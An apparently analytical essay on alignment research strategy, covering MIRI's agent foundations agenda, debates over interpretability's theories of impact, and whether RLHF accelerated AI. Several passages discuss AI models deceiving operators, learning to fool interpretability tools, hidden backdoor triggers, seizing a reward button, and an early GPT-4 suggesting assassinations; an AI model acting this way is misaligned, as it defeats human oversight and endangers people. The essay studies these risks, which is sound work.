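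One of the agenda's topics was decision theory. Suppose two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. A program that uses standard causal reasoning against an exact copy of itself treats the copy's move as fixed. Defecting then looks better whatever the copy does, so both programs defect and get 1 point each, when they would have got 3 each by cooperating. Even if the other player makes the same choice only 98 per cent of the time, a cooperator can expect 0.98 × 3 = 2.94 points and a defector 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 = 1.08.

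This calculation is easy once someone has decided that the other player counts as a copy. Soares and Fallenstein asked what should count as a copy, for instance whether a player running the same algorithm in a different programming language does. They thought the question would matter in practice because capable systems will deal with people and programs that predict their actions.

The agent foundations researchers chose problems that people could start on immediately, that few others were studying and that would help with alignment in particular. They left out formal verification of programs because many people already worked on it. They also looked for problems that couldn't safely be left to AI systems. A system with a reason to deceive its operators would still have reason to improve its own vision, so people could leave vision research to it, but they couldn't safely let it design its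 own willingness to accept correction.

They responded to the worry that the work might prove irrelevant by saying that all advance work carries this risk, and that starting now was wiser than trying to produce all the theory at the last minute. This answers someone who would rather wait, but it doesn't help someone choose between this research and other alignment research that could also start now. A reader of *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a discussion of the document, had a different doubt. He thought safety theory and AI capabilities had to develop together. In his experience, even a primitive prototype was immensely useful for thinking about safety.

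### Dewey's assessment for a funder

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy, assessed the central part of the agenda, which MIRI called "highly reliable agent design". He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed arguments for it. None of them seemed both convincing and faithful to MIRI's views, so he used a simple one instead. If developers have no satisfying description of how an AI system should reason, they will make many design mistakes, and even small mistakes in a very powerful system could cause a catastrophe.

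Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying in the ways MIRI described, and that some mistakes would be catastrophic. But he gave three reasons for doubting that MIRI's research would provide the missing confidence.

Dewey's first doubt was whether MIRI's theories were relevant. He could find no case in which anyone had used a complete set of axioms for an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real one. The nearest example was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent that Marcus Hutter published in 2000. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told Dewey that it had inspired them, but he knew of no one who had applied it to a real system. He gave MIRI's theories roughly a 25 per cent chance of applying to early advanced AI, and much of that chance came from the possibility that such AI wouldn't resemble the machine learning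 of 2017.

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, answered that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used. He thought the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes was a better precedent for useful basic theory. These are good examples of theory that mattered, but people remember them because they succeeded, so they don't show how often comparable attempts fail.

Dewey's second doubt was that few AI researchers supported the work. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review MIRI's papers, and they mostly thought the research had little potential to reduce the risk. Dewey considered whether poor communication was the reason, since MIRI worked outside academia and wrote in an unusual style. He believed something like this had happened with its decision theory, which he rated highly as philosophy although few philosophers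 had taken it up. But academics had taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, such as how to make a system accept correction, and poor communication would have held those topics back too.

The third doubt was about counterfactual impact. Dewey thought there was about a 75 per cent chance that other research was more promising, especially research on training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such a system wouldn't have to model human values perfectly. Christiano had argued that even a vague understanding of people is enough to know that they don't want to be killed, and that a system with roughly the right idea will ask before doing anything drastic. The approach also suited the AI of the time, and if it had hidden flaws, Dewey expected some to show up in early systems while people could still respond.

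Dewey estimated a 20 per cent chance that MIRI's theory would significantly help developers if it reached maturity and people did little other alignment research. He lowered this to 10 per cent to account for other research. If his doubts were independent, and a 75 per cent chance of something better meant a 75 per cent chance that the theory added nothing, the result would be 0.2 × 0.25, or 5 per cent. His estimate of 10 per cent makes sense if the theory is more likely to be useful when learning from people fails. He allowed for this, since he thought some parts of the theory might be necessary to make learned reasoning reliable.

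All these figures are conditional on the theory reaching maturity. In the first section's notation, Dewey estimated the later links of the chain but left out P(R), the chance that researchers find the result. If P(R) was one in five, the project as a whole had about a 2 per cent chance of significantly helping.

Dewey still favoured funding some of the work, because few other people would do it if MIRI stopped and because continuing it would show whether he was wrong about its relevance. He thought MIRI was already about the right size. A reader who shared the assessment in *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's highly reliable agent design work* quoted a similar argument, that MIRI's research was useful because it relied on a combination of assumptions no other group was exploring.

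### What MIRI concluded

MIRI had begun to spread its efforts before Dewey wrote. In *New paper* (2016), it announced that it would spend about half its research time on a second agenda, which aimed to make advanced machine learning systems behave as their operators intend. In 2017 it started a third programme, which took up much of its attention.

MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) explained that solutions to its research problems would help by removing confusion, so that future developers could see the problem clearly. The solutions wouldn't directly tell anyone how to build safe AI. MIRI compared this with the history of infinity, a concept that baffled the best mathematicians of 1700 but that a student today can learn to think about coherently.

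This justification differs from the aim of giving developers a precise theory to build from, and the mathematics doesn't have to achieve as much. It also makes progress harder to check. Soares admitted that outsiders would have to judge the new programme mostly by abstract arguments, with few demonstrations to support them.

The 2018 update lists the results MIRI was proudest of, including logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. MIRI said this gave at least a clue about why people use the word "probably" in mathematics. The list also includes several decision theories for cases like the game between copies, and early statements of problems that other researchers later worked on. In 2020 MIRI's researchers published two further frameworks. Cartesian frames treats the boundary between an agent and its surroundings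 as something to derive, whereas earlier models assumed it. Infra-Bayesianism describes how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities under consideration.

The idea that has probably mattered most to other alignment researchers is that training a system for one goal can produce a system that pursues another. MIRI compared this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes and produced people who use birth control. In 2018 MIRI mentioned, as part of its agent foundations work, a forthcoming paper on the subject by Evan Hubinger, Scott Garrabrant and others. Christiano singled out similar arguments in the 2021 session described in the first section. But the idea depends on very little of the agenda's mathematics, and people might well have reached it without the rest of the agenda.

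MIRI's 2017 programme went worse. Its researchers looked for a new foundation for AI that didn't depend on gradient descent, using software experiments to test ideas quickly. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He didn't know whether they had executed it badly, the subject was too hard or the theory was wrong. Outsiders couldn't tell either, because MIRI had kept most of the work private.

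MIRI was scaling back its newer programme and continued agent foundations for another three and a half years, although people sometimes read that statement as the end of agent foundations. MIRI's later change of direction came with a new view of how much time was left. *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, by its new chief executive, reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some of the staff expected. In an internal poll in autumn 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median of 9 years until AI with general human ability. MIRI now thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, so it prioritised policy and public communication. One member of staff disagreed and wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research because that was what it did best.

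In June 2024 MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team. MIRI said that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about such work producing significant results soon enough. Some readers found this odd. One asked why MIRI, if it wanted governments to halt AI development, would drop research that people could finish during the halt. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the leadership didn't have enough hope in this particular research to keep supporting it, though he was glad it existed. Another reader had drafted an open letter against the decision, but after talking to the team he changed his mind and came to think they would do better in an organisation that believed in their work.

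The researchers carried on separately. Abram Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote that he had been out of a job for over a month and had not yet found funding, but was returning to the problems he considered most important. An adviser to the team expected most of them to continue under an umbrella organisation, each pursuing their own agenda. Wentworth's work on abstraction addresses many of the same questions, and ARC also looks for mathematical guarantees, though its researchers start from trained networks.

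MIRI's fourth premise has held up well. Developers reached very capable systems without first having the theory, using methods that nobody fully understands. But this also made the agenda less likely to help, because developers who can make progress without a theory have little reason to wait for one. Dewey's forecast about relevance looks right too, since today's leading systems are large neural networks trained partly on human judgements. Nobody has yet tested his separate hope that such training would be enough to make far more capable systems safe.

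### Nineteen reasons to look inside a network

The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the field's ambitious aim of completely specifying what a neural network computes, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode. The argument that this would make AI safer has four premises.

1. Two networks can behave alike in every test that developers run and differently elsewhere.
2. The difference must have some basis in the networks' internal workings, which researchers can record and alter as they like.
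3. People can translate enough of those workings into terms they understand.
4. Somebody can then use the translation to make a better decision than they would have made without it.

Nanda's *A longlist of theories of impact for interpretability* (2022) is mostly about the fourth premise. He had heard many arguments for how interpretability research would reduce the risk from AI, and collected nineteen of them in a few hours. Many overlap, and most involve one of four mechanisms.

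| Mechanism | How it would help | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing | Researchers find deception or a bad goal in a finished model | The developer can't fix what they find |
| Better training | Developers reward or penalise what a tool shows inside the model | The model learns to fool the tool |
| Knowledge | Researchers learn how networks develop and test theories about future ones | Simpler experiments teach the same lessons first |
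| Persuasion and trust | Evidence from inside models convinces sceptics, regulators or rival developers | People ignore warnings that fall short of proof |

A small discussion group rated the nineteen arguments and gave the highest rating to the idea that interpretability would speed up all other alignment research. Nanda warned readers not to take these quick ratings seriously. Auditing a finished model was the most controversial of the arguments that scored well.

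Nanda was hopeful about audits because ordinary training gives a model no feedback on how its thoughts look from inside, so even a very skilful deceiver might not know how to hide them. Others in the group preferred to use the tools during training, because they thought a skilful deceiver could develop only from a clumsy one, which the tools would catch. Nanda feared that training against a tool would break it, a problem that Hubinger's tree addresses with its robust levels. A reader also questioned Nanda's comparison to a person whose mind is open to sophisticated aliens, and suggested that human inspectors would be more like five-year-olds to a powerful AI.

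Rohin Shah, who later led the Google DeepMind safety plan described in the previous section, objected to audits for another reason. An audit that finds nothing wrong with a safe model changes nothing. If the audit finds that the model is dangerous, the developer holds the model back, and somebody less careful may release a similar one. The audit then helps only if the evidence convinces people who were undecided and the delay lasts long enough to be useful. A year later, Shah thought he had undersold audits, because rivals worry less about a developer known to audit its models thoroughly and so may feel less need to race.

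Another reader pointed out that an audit is of little direct use to developers who don't understand their mistakes. Suppose each attempt at training has a 30 per cent chance of producing a dangerous model, and the audit always detects a dangerous model. If the attempts were independent, the chance that three in a row were dangerous would be 0.3³, or less than 3 per cent, and the developer could keep trying. But successive attempts use much the same methods. If the danger came entirely from a flaw in the methods, the chance of three dangerous models would still be 30 per cent. The audit would prevent the release of a dangerous model, but the developer would still have no safe one to release.

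### The claim that other methods are cheaper

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) argued against nearly the whole list. His main claim was that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. He also complained that researchers tried to serve too many purposes at once, when pursuing each one directly would be more effective.

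One argument Segerie criticised was that interpretability helps people predict future systems. Nanda's example was the induction head, a mechanism that lets a language model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text. Models acquire this ability suddenly during training, which suggests that other abilities could also appear suddenly. Segerie replied that researchers didn't need to look inside a model to learn this. They could measure its errors throughout training, or test whether it could copy a random sequence. Interpretability added only that the improvement coincided with the appearance of induction heads. He made the same complaint about "grokking", in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. He said researchers had seen this happen before anyone explained it, and he asked for counterexamples.

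Segerie thought that researchers were nowhere near being able to detect deception. He estimated that they had reached the second of Hubinger's eight levels, and only the top two would deal with deceptive models. One well-known paper had traced how GPT-2, a small language model, chooses between two names when completing a sentence. It explained why the model ranked "Mary" above "John", but not why those two names were candidates in the first place. In another project, researchers studied a network with only two layers. After four refinements, their explanation recovered 86 per cent of the performance they were trying to account for.

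He also doubted that a complete catalogue of a model's features would make the model safe. A feature that responds to pictures of guns may mean that the model is dangerous, or only that it can recognise guns. Dangerous abilities such as hacking depend on many harmless parts working together. And a model may contain no thought of deception to find. Hubinger had compared such a model to a cleaning robot that has no plan for a jungle because it has never been in one. Similarly, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan to do so, but still take the chance when it comes.

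Segerie listed easier ways to study deception. Researchers could search for prompts that expose it, check a model's answers for consistency, monitor the plans it writes down, or deliberately build small models that deceive. He thought that if DeepMind announced it had caught a language model deceiving people, it would most likely have done so with ordinary prompts. He made some exceptions to his criticism, such as looking for the part of a network that holds its goal and changing it, which he considered promising because nobody would have to understand the rest of the network.

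A critic in the comments on *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* objected that Segerie listed alternatives without showing that they were valuable. This is a serious gap, because his main claim compares them with interpretability. The alternatives also share a weakness. Prompts and consistency checks would never expose the model described in the previous section, which misbehaves only after seeing the solution to an unsolved code-breaking problem. So Segerie's claim is most convincing for failures that careful testing can reveal, and least convincing for the hidden failures that made many people want interpretability.

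A critic of interpretability can use the same example to argue that no method could find such a trigger, since the problem may be as hard as breaking a code. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* answers that the example shows only that undetectable behaviour is possible. A network has to learn its behaviour through gradient descent, and the behaviours it can learn that way may be much easier to detect than the worst ones a programmer could construct. This is plausible, but it would be less reassuring if a capable model tried to hide something.

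Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, replied to Segerie's post that the whole approach was the wrong way to reason about new science, because big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. Nanda largely agreed with Ngo and Shah. Looking back at his list, he thought its main point stood, that the research could help in many ways, but he was less sure that researchers should think about theories of impact from day to day. He thought they might sometimes do as well by doing good science and taking easy opportunities to be useful, and he preferred keeping several theories in mind to planning carefully around one fragile one.

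Ngo's breakthroughs, like the unforeseen benefits discussed in the first section, could come from any ambitious science, so they don't help a funder choose between projects. Researchers also seem to have wanted more guidance than Nanda's preference for good science offers. *Impact stories for model internals* describes an exercise for a workshop in the summer of 2023. Many attendees were excited about the work, and the organiser wanted to help them think through what they were aiming for.

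### From understanding to results

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Nanda, published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. According to *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, the team wanted the field to move from the ambitious goal of understanding networks to pragmatic work, and to measure progress by experimental feedback on problems relevant to safety. This accepts much of Segerie's criticism. Comparing an interpretability tool with methods that never look inside the model shows whether those methods work just as well. But the team responded by changing how it did interpretability, while Segerie had wanted people to consider other research.

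*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that this compromise gets the worst of both approaches. Looking inside a network takes extra effort that competing methods don't require. If projects survive only by beating those methods, the field will keep whatever scores well and drop work that produces understanding without an immediate gain. The essay's example is tools that describe a model's internal activity in ordinary language. Nobody can trace a description to the specific activity that produced it, and the tool may invent thoughts the model never had. The essay concludes that such tools fail both as explanations and as monitors. It advises researchers to commit either to understanding the network or to improving measured results.

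Suppose one project improves the detection of harmful requests by 2 percentage points this year. Another would reveal how models represent their goals, but it needs four years and improves no score before then. A team that judges projects strictly by their yearly scores will cancel the second, even if it is worth far more. To avoid this, the team could reserve some of its staff for slow work, or judge that work by whether later experiments confirm surprising predictions it makes about a model.

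Researchers without outside tests can deceive themselves about how much they understand. Segerie mentioned several projects that had automatically labelled the neurons of image-recognition networks, but he saw no sign that they had changed how anyone made such systems safer. A comparison with simpler methods would have shown this sooner. But quick feedback isn't enough to rescue an agenda whose underlying idea is wrong or too hard. MIRI's 2017 programme failed even though it was built around fast experiments.

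### What an outcome says about a decision

A MIRI employee, commenting on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* in a personal capacity, called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk" when MIRI set it up, and said it had produced a lot of good research. The employee also said that a large research push around 2020 came to essentially nothing, but had still been absolutely the right bet. That could be correct, because an agenda with a 10 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe may be well worth funding even though it will probably fail.

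For the same reason, a failure says little about whether the agenda was worth trying. Suppose good agendas succeed 10 per cent of the time and poor ones 1 per cent, and that an observer thinks a given agenda is equally likely to be either. If it fails, the probability that it was a good one becomes

0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.48

which is hardly lower than before. If it succeeds, the probability rises to about 0.91. A failure would tell the observer much more if supporters had promised a likely success. If they had claimed a 60 per cent chance and a sceptic had said 10 per cent, the failure would make the sceptic's view 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, times as probable relative to theirs. This is one reason to ask people for numbers before they start.

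The end of MIRI's team doesn't settle whether Dewey's 10 per cent was right, however. His figure was the chance that a mature theory would help. He hadn't estimated the chance that the theory would mature in time, and it didn't. Estimates of the time available had also shortened. The survey that Ord used in 2014 implied about 26 years until roughly human-level AI. MIRI gave up after ten years, when its own researchers expected such AI within another nine. Someone who thought in 2014 that 26 years would be enough may have made a reasonable bet, given what people knew then.

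Successes are hard to judge too, because somebody else might have found the same result. Suppose an interpretability team discovers a mechanism in 2022 that another team would have discovered in 2024. The first team contributed two years of earlier knowledge, which matters only if somebody used it in those two years or built on it to reach something later. Citations can't show this, since people cite whoever published first. Better evidence would be a second team that was already close to the same result, or a long period in which nobody else was looking. MIRI has a stronger claim to the second kind of evidence because so few people worked on its problems, though it has a weaker claim that anyone used the answers.

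Most people who have judged these two agendas had a stake in them. MIRI's leaders had spent years on the research they gave up, which makes their pessimism more credible than an outsider's, but the people who still do the work draw a different conclusion from the same record. One reader of MIRI's 2024 announcement asked for a proper post-mortem of the agent foundations work. It would need to cover the private research too, and to identify which of Soares's three explanations fits the failure of the 2017 programme.

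Even a perfect account of both agendas would be weak evidence about research in general. People remember agent foundations because it was early and controversial, and interpretability because it grew large. A fairer study would list every alignment agenda proposed in, say, 2016, including those that ended after one paper, and follow all of them to the present. It would also record what each group expected at the start, so later readers could separate bad judgement from bad luck.

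## Alignment research that also speeds up AI

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, worked so well that companies built their products on it. Some alignment researchers believe that it brought dangerous AI closer, whereas critics of agent foundations and interpretability mostly complain that the research has achieved too little. In the first section's chain of probabilities, a project like RLHF can produce a relevant result that developers adopt and still make things worse.

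### Three meanings of "dual use"

People call this kind of research dual-use, a term with at least three meanings. Outside alignment, it describes a single technology with good and bad uses, such as nuclear technology, which can supply electricity or bombs. Both uses are apparent from the technology alone. Alignment researchers often use the term for work that makes current AI systems both better aligned and more capable. Steiner, whose game the second section described, uses it for a prerequisite to both good and bad later technologies, so whether research counts as dual-use in his sense depends on what other people go on to build.

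A training method that makes a chatbot slightly more helpful and better at arithmetic improves both alignment and capabilities, but it may not lead to further advances. A theory of how networks represent goals might change no product for years, then prove necessary for building both safe and unsafe superintelligence. Steiner worried less about research that makes existing products 5 per cent better than about research that unlocks new abilities. He suggested asking whether other people would want to use a result, and what they would use it for besides alignment.

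Other people will nearly always want a technique that gets AI to do what its owner intends, because a clever system that ignores its owner is worthless. Steiner found this partly reassuring, since a technique that controls AI well enough to make bad AI feasible should also work for good AI. But a technique can work on weak systems and fail on strong ones. Suppose a company trains a system to make a person press a reward button. While the system is weak, its best strategy is to do the task it is given, and the company makes money. That money could help pay for a much more capable system, on which the technique might fail because the system takes control of the button instead.

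### Two tanks and a ratio

Andrew Critch's picture of an alignment tank and a capabilities tank, from the second section, suggests judging a project by its ratio of alignment progress to capabilities progress. It doesn't imply that the ratio has to be above one.

Suppose the alignment tank needs 12 more units and fills at 1 unit a year, while the capabilities tank needs 100 and fills at 10 a year. Dangerous AI arrives in 10 years and alignment is ready in 12, which is too late. A project that adds 3 units to alignment and 5 to capabilities changes these dates to 9.5 and 9 years, so alignment is now ready in time, even though the project did more for capabilities. In general, if a project adds *a* units to alignment and *c* to capabilities, and everyone else fills the tanks at rates r_A and r_C, it improves the odds when

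a/c > r_A/r_C

In this example the threshold is only one tenth, so "my work helps alignment more than capabilities" is a weaker defence than it sounds. Nobody has a common unit for measuring the two, and the threshold depends on what everyone else is doing.

The ratio also leaves out serial depth, meaning how much of the research has to happen in sequence. *A note about differential technological development* gives an example in which alignment needs 25 years of sequential research and 900 researcher-years of work that people can do in parallel. If AI is due in 26 years, a project that completes all 900 researcher-years but brings AI two years closer is fatal, because only 24 years remain. The same can happen in the tank example. If the alignment tank takes at least 9.8 years to fill, however many people help, the project above leaves alignment 0.3 years late. A project that added the same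 3 units without advancing capabilities would leave it 0.2 years early.

Some capabilities researchers argue that they help alignment by building the systems that alignment researchers need to study, and that many more people will want to work on alignment once it is urgent. The note accepts for the sake of argument that this would supply plenty of researcher-years, but says there will probably be only a handful of calendar years to use them in. It argues that many people working at once can observe how models behave, but that finding the right concepts may take a generation or more of researchers. How much weight people give this objection depends almost entirely on whether they expect alignment research to be mostly serial, with each step waiting on earlier ones.

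Alignment progress may itself need to be divided into kinds. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* argues that RLHF helps a lot with the alignment a company needs to sell a product, and much less with the alignment that would stop a superintelligence from killing everyone. It also describes researchers at companies who look for a project with a good ratio of alignment progress to capabilities progress, fail to find one, and settle for a project just good enough that they can tell their acquaintances a positive story about it. According to the essay, people who have many ideas and readily drop them will probably do better than people devoted to one.

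### Bostrom's principle and Nielsen's doubts

In 2002, Nick Bostrom named the broader idea "differential technological development", which means trying to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. In AI, it usually means getting alignment ahead of capabilities.

Bostrom's own list of technologies to promote included superintelligence. He thought that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that having it early would help them survive others, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspected that few people would now put superintelligence on such a list, and wondered how far the choice depends on which danger people happen to be talking about. (Michael Nielsen works at the Astera Institute, and has written several essays on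 the risks of advanced AI.)

Nielsen asked whether the category of protective work is defined well enough to be useful. A shield against nuclear missiles looks defensive, but a country that feels safe behind one may be more willing to strike first. Some people have told him that brain-computer interfaces are obviously protective because they would help people keep up with AI, while others have told him they are obviously dangerous because a company or government could use them to control people. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who withholds it from the other side. Nielsen reached no firm conclusion, but he wanted diverse, independent people to keep reassessing whether a given line of work is protective.

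He also asked which protective technologies today's markets and institutions already support, which important ones they neglect and why, and what would have to change. Markets do well at making technology safer when customers suffer the harm immediately and can see its cause. For example, after three of the first commercial jet airliners crashed within a year, rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer ones. Markets do badly when the harm is delayed or hard to measure, or when it falls on strangers.

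By this test, a company needs no encouragement to stop its chatbot insulting customers, but it has much less reason to spend money on reducing a small chance of a worldwide catastrophe. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) called alignment work a form of market-supplied safety that makes powerful AI easier to sell while leaving other kinds of safety undersupplied. That description fits most work on chatbots, but it fits a project such as the search for an exploration guarantee much less well, because no customer is asking for one.

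### Why Christiano worked on RLHF

In RLHF, people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second rates highly. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explained why he worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people, perhaps helped by AI assistants, to judge a system's actions by their expected consequences and train it to act well by that standard. He knew this might fail, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could do irreversible harm.

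Most of the researchers Christiano spoke to had a more practical objection. They thought human judgements were too expensive to train on, so they took no interest in what would go wrong after such training. Christiano wanted to remove that obstacle and get people working on the harder problems. Other methods, such as debate, also need a model that learns from an expensive judge. He thought it was difficult to persuade anyone to study a speculative failure of RLHF before a working version existed.

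The first experiments used simple simulated tasks. Christiano then hoped to have a version for language models by mid-2018, but a larger team under Geoffrey Irving finished the first one in 2019. Later work made the method ready for products. *What just happened?*, a critical history by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes what followed. OpenAI applied RLHF to its language models in InstructGPT. Another team, led by John Schulman, built WebGPT, which could browse the internet. Schulman argued that looking things up would make models more honest, and this argument attracted several researchers who cared about alignment. A member of the team later described ChatGPT, released in November 2022, as "WebGPT minus the Web".

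### How much RLHF sped things up

Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI, but not the top 10. He estimated that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent during those years and brought powerful AI a few days closer. These estimates are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days. He thought RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well. He also thought it was increasingly likely that someone else would have developed it.

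In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) thought Christiano was only partially facing up to the effects of his work. Users had easily got Tay, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, to do terrible things. If ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, Nielsen wrote, AI would still be getting minor mentions on page 19 of the *New York Times*.

Oliver Habryka, the most persistent critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, attributed about $10 billion of extra investment in AI to ChatGPT, and at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Christiano first called the $10 billion unreasonable, but largely accepted it when he learned that Habryka was counting a total of $200–500 billion a year, so the increase was 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano guessed that without ChatGPT's release powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks,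 partly because he expected the new money to go more directly into advanced AI. On Habryka's figures, RLHF alone accounts for at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano's estimate of a few days covers only his own involvement, after allowing for what others would have done, so the two estimates don't measure quite the same thing.

Speeding up AI by a few weeks was probably worth it if RLHF let alignment researchers start on harder problems a year sooner, but probably not if it only gave them a better chatbot to study.

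If somebody else would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work on it did less good as well as less harm. One reader said that, in that case, the work had made no difference. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters. He is right, but then he can't claim a year's head start on safety while treating the same head start for companies as inevitable.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

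| What to find out | What would favour Christiano | What would favour his critics |
|---|---|---|
| Did ChatGPT need RLHF? | A chatbot trained on good dialogues, with the same underlying model and interface, does about as well | That chatbot embarrasses its maker as soon as users provoke it |
| Would others have developed it soon? | Teams with no interest in alignment were already starting | All the early teams grew out of OpenAI's safety work |
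| Did an early start help with harder problems? | Research that needed RLHF produced useful results before companies would have adopted it anyway | The later research worked only on models that companies built afterwards |
| Did it hide problems? | RLHF gave researchers realistic failures to study | Models looked safe, and researchers or regulators relaxed |

OpenAI had released two versions of its model that came close to testing whether RLHF was needed. It trained text-davinci-002 on outputs that reviewers had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 showed a real but modest improvement. But the two versions may have differed in other ways, and results on ordinary tasks are weak evidence of how a chatbot behaves when thousands of people are trying to provoke it.

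Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which he thought was useless as a product because its replies were erratic and aggressive. He relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Another commenter thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF didn't. *What just happened?* adds OpenAI's finding that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. This counts against Christiano only if OpenAI had already trained the larger model on good examples, and according to the history, it had. Otherwise it shows only that some such training helps, which nobody disputed. Several commenters credited ChatGPT's success mostly to its free, simple interface.

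The evidence about other teams is also mixed. Habryka said that Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, was the only other company with its own RLHF system before ChatGPT. Christiano was confident that Schulman would have developed RLHF or something equally good. But Schulman also cared about safety, so his case is weak evidence that someone would have developed it purely for profit.

Christiano conceded the most on the third question. He thought the best argument against the claim that he had much impact was that most of the research meant to follow RLHF hadn't worked well on GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar methods to work on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. Researchers could have spent those years on something else and picked up RLHF when companies adopted it. This is probably the most damaging point in the exchange, because the early start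 was the main benefit.

RLHF teaches a model to avoid outputs that look bad, but some harmful outputs look fine. Christiano answered this concern by saying that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or with deliberately weak judges, and that this gives them realistic examples of a model misleading the people who rate it. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) partly supports both sides. Its author's impression is that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

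Christiano also argued that holding RLHF back would have created an overhang, in which people underestimate AI for longer and then catch up abruptly. *What just happened?* objects that people have used this argument to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would limit progress later. If they speed up every input, nothing is left to limit progress. Anyone who uses the overhang argument should therefore say what the remaining limit is, though the objection doesn't show that overhangs never happen.

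Christiano thought the stronger criticism of safety researchers was that they had helped train large language models at all. According to the history, Dario Amodei justified scaling up OpenAI's models partly by arguing that alignment research needed models that could discuss human values. If so, RLHF may have sped up AI most by giving OpenAI a reason to build bigger models.

### Whether a small field can matter

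Many researchers dismiss these worries because their field is so small. Steiner estimated in 2023 that there were about 300 alignment researchers and 300,000 people working on AI, but he thought this comparison was misleading because the relevant subfields can be small. For example, a major machine learning conference in 2022 had only about 50 papers on robustness (reliable performance on unusual inputs) in deep learning, so one good paper would be a fiftieth of the subfield. Most of those papers offered quick fixes for current models. He guessed that there were effectively about ten competitors doing the kind of robustness research that matters for superintelligence.

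The count of 50 covers one conference in one year. If other conferences and journals together published four times as many such papers, one paper would be 1/250 of the year's work. The guess of ten has less support. Steiner justified it by saying that most AI research isn't aimed at the distant future, which was true but doesn't imply a specific number.

Even if ten is right, a researcher's share of a subfield is different from her share of progress towards superintelligence. Suppose an eleventh researcher adds a tenth to the group's output for a year. The group's results then arrive at most about 37 days sooner. Superintelligence arrives less than a day sooner if robustness makes up 2 per cent of the remaining work, but the full 37 days sooner if robustness is the only work left. Steiner's argument shows that a researcher can't assume her effect is zero, but the size of that effect depends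 mostly on whether her subject is a bottleneck.

In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) cite a team that increased how much text a model can handle at once and said interpretability research had made this possible. Guest and colleagues still expected such accidental insights to be a small part of progress, because so many people are trying to make AI more capable on purpose. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from ordinary AI research at Google.

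The AI industry has since grown much larger. *What just happened?* reports that AI investment accounted for 39 per cent of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Companies openly race towards superintelligence, so Steiner's ten competitors must now be many more, and a single outsider's paper probably matters less than it did. But Nielsen observes that the large companies spend more on alignment as they grow, and their researchers can see their results in a product within months.

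Small individual effects can also add up. If a thousand alignment researchers each brought powerful AI a tenth of a day closer every year, together they would bring it 100 days closer every year, though none of them would notice. According to the history, when researchers said somebody else would do the work anyway, that person was often an alignment researcher at another company who was saying the same thing. Each could be right that the work would happen without her, even though the group as a whole could have waited.

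### Who adopts the result

A technique's effects depend on who uses it. Interpretability tools may expose a deceptive model, but they also help developers find ordinary faults and build the next model faster. A truthful AI will give true answers to someone who wants to build an unsafe AI. Guest and colleagues describe an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained with RLHF only to be helpful. When a tester posed as an opponent of AI, the model suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. OpenAI then used further RLHF to make the model refuse such requests.

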